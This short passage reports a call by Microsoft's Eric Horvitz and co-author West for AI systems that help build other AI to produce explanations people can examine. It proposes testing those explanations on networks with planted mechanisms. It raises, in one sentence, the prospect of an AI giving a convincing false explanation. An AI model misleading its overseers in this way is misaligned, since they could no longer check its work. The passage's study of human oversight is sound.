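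More recently, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West have called for new benchmarks and tools for understanding AI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they worry that AI systems now help design and improve other AI systems faster than people can follow. They want AI systems involved in their own development to produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.

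Horvitz and West treat both time and human attention as scarce, since each new generation of models could arrive before people have understood the last. Automated researchers might ease the labour shortage, and could eventually invent methods as well as apply them. But Horvitz and West's proposal works only if people can tell a true explanation from a convincing false one. Researchers could test this on networks with planted mechanisms. The AI system that designed a network would explain it, and the researchers would check whether readers could use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. If readers did no better than they could without the explanation, requiring more explanations would add to their reading without improving their understanding.
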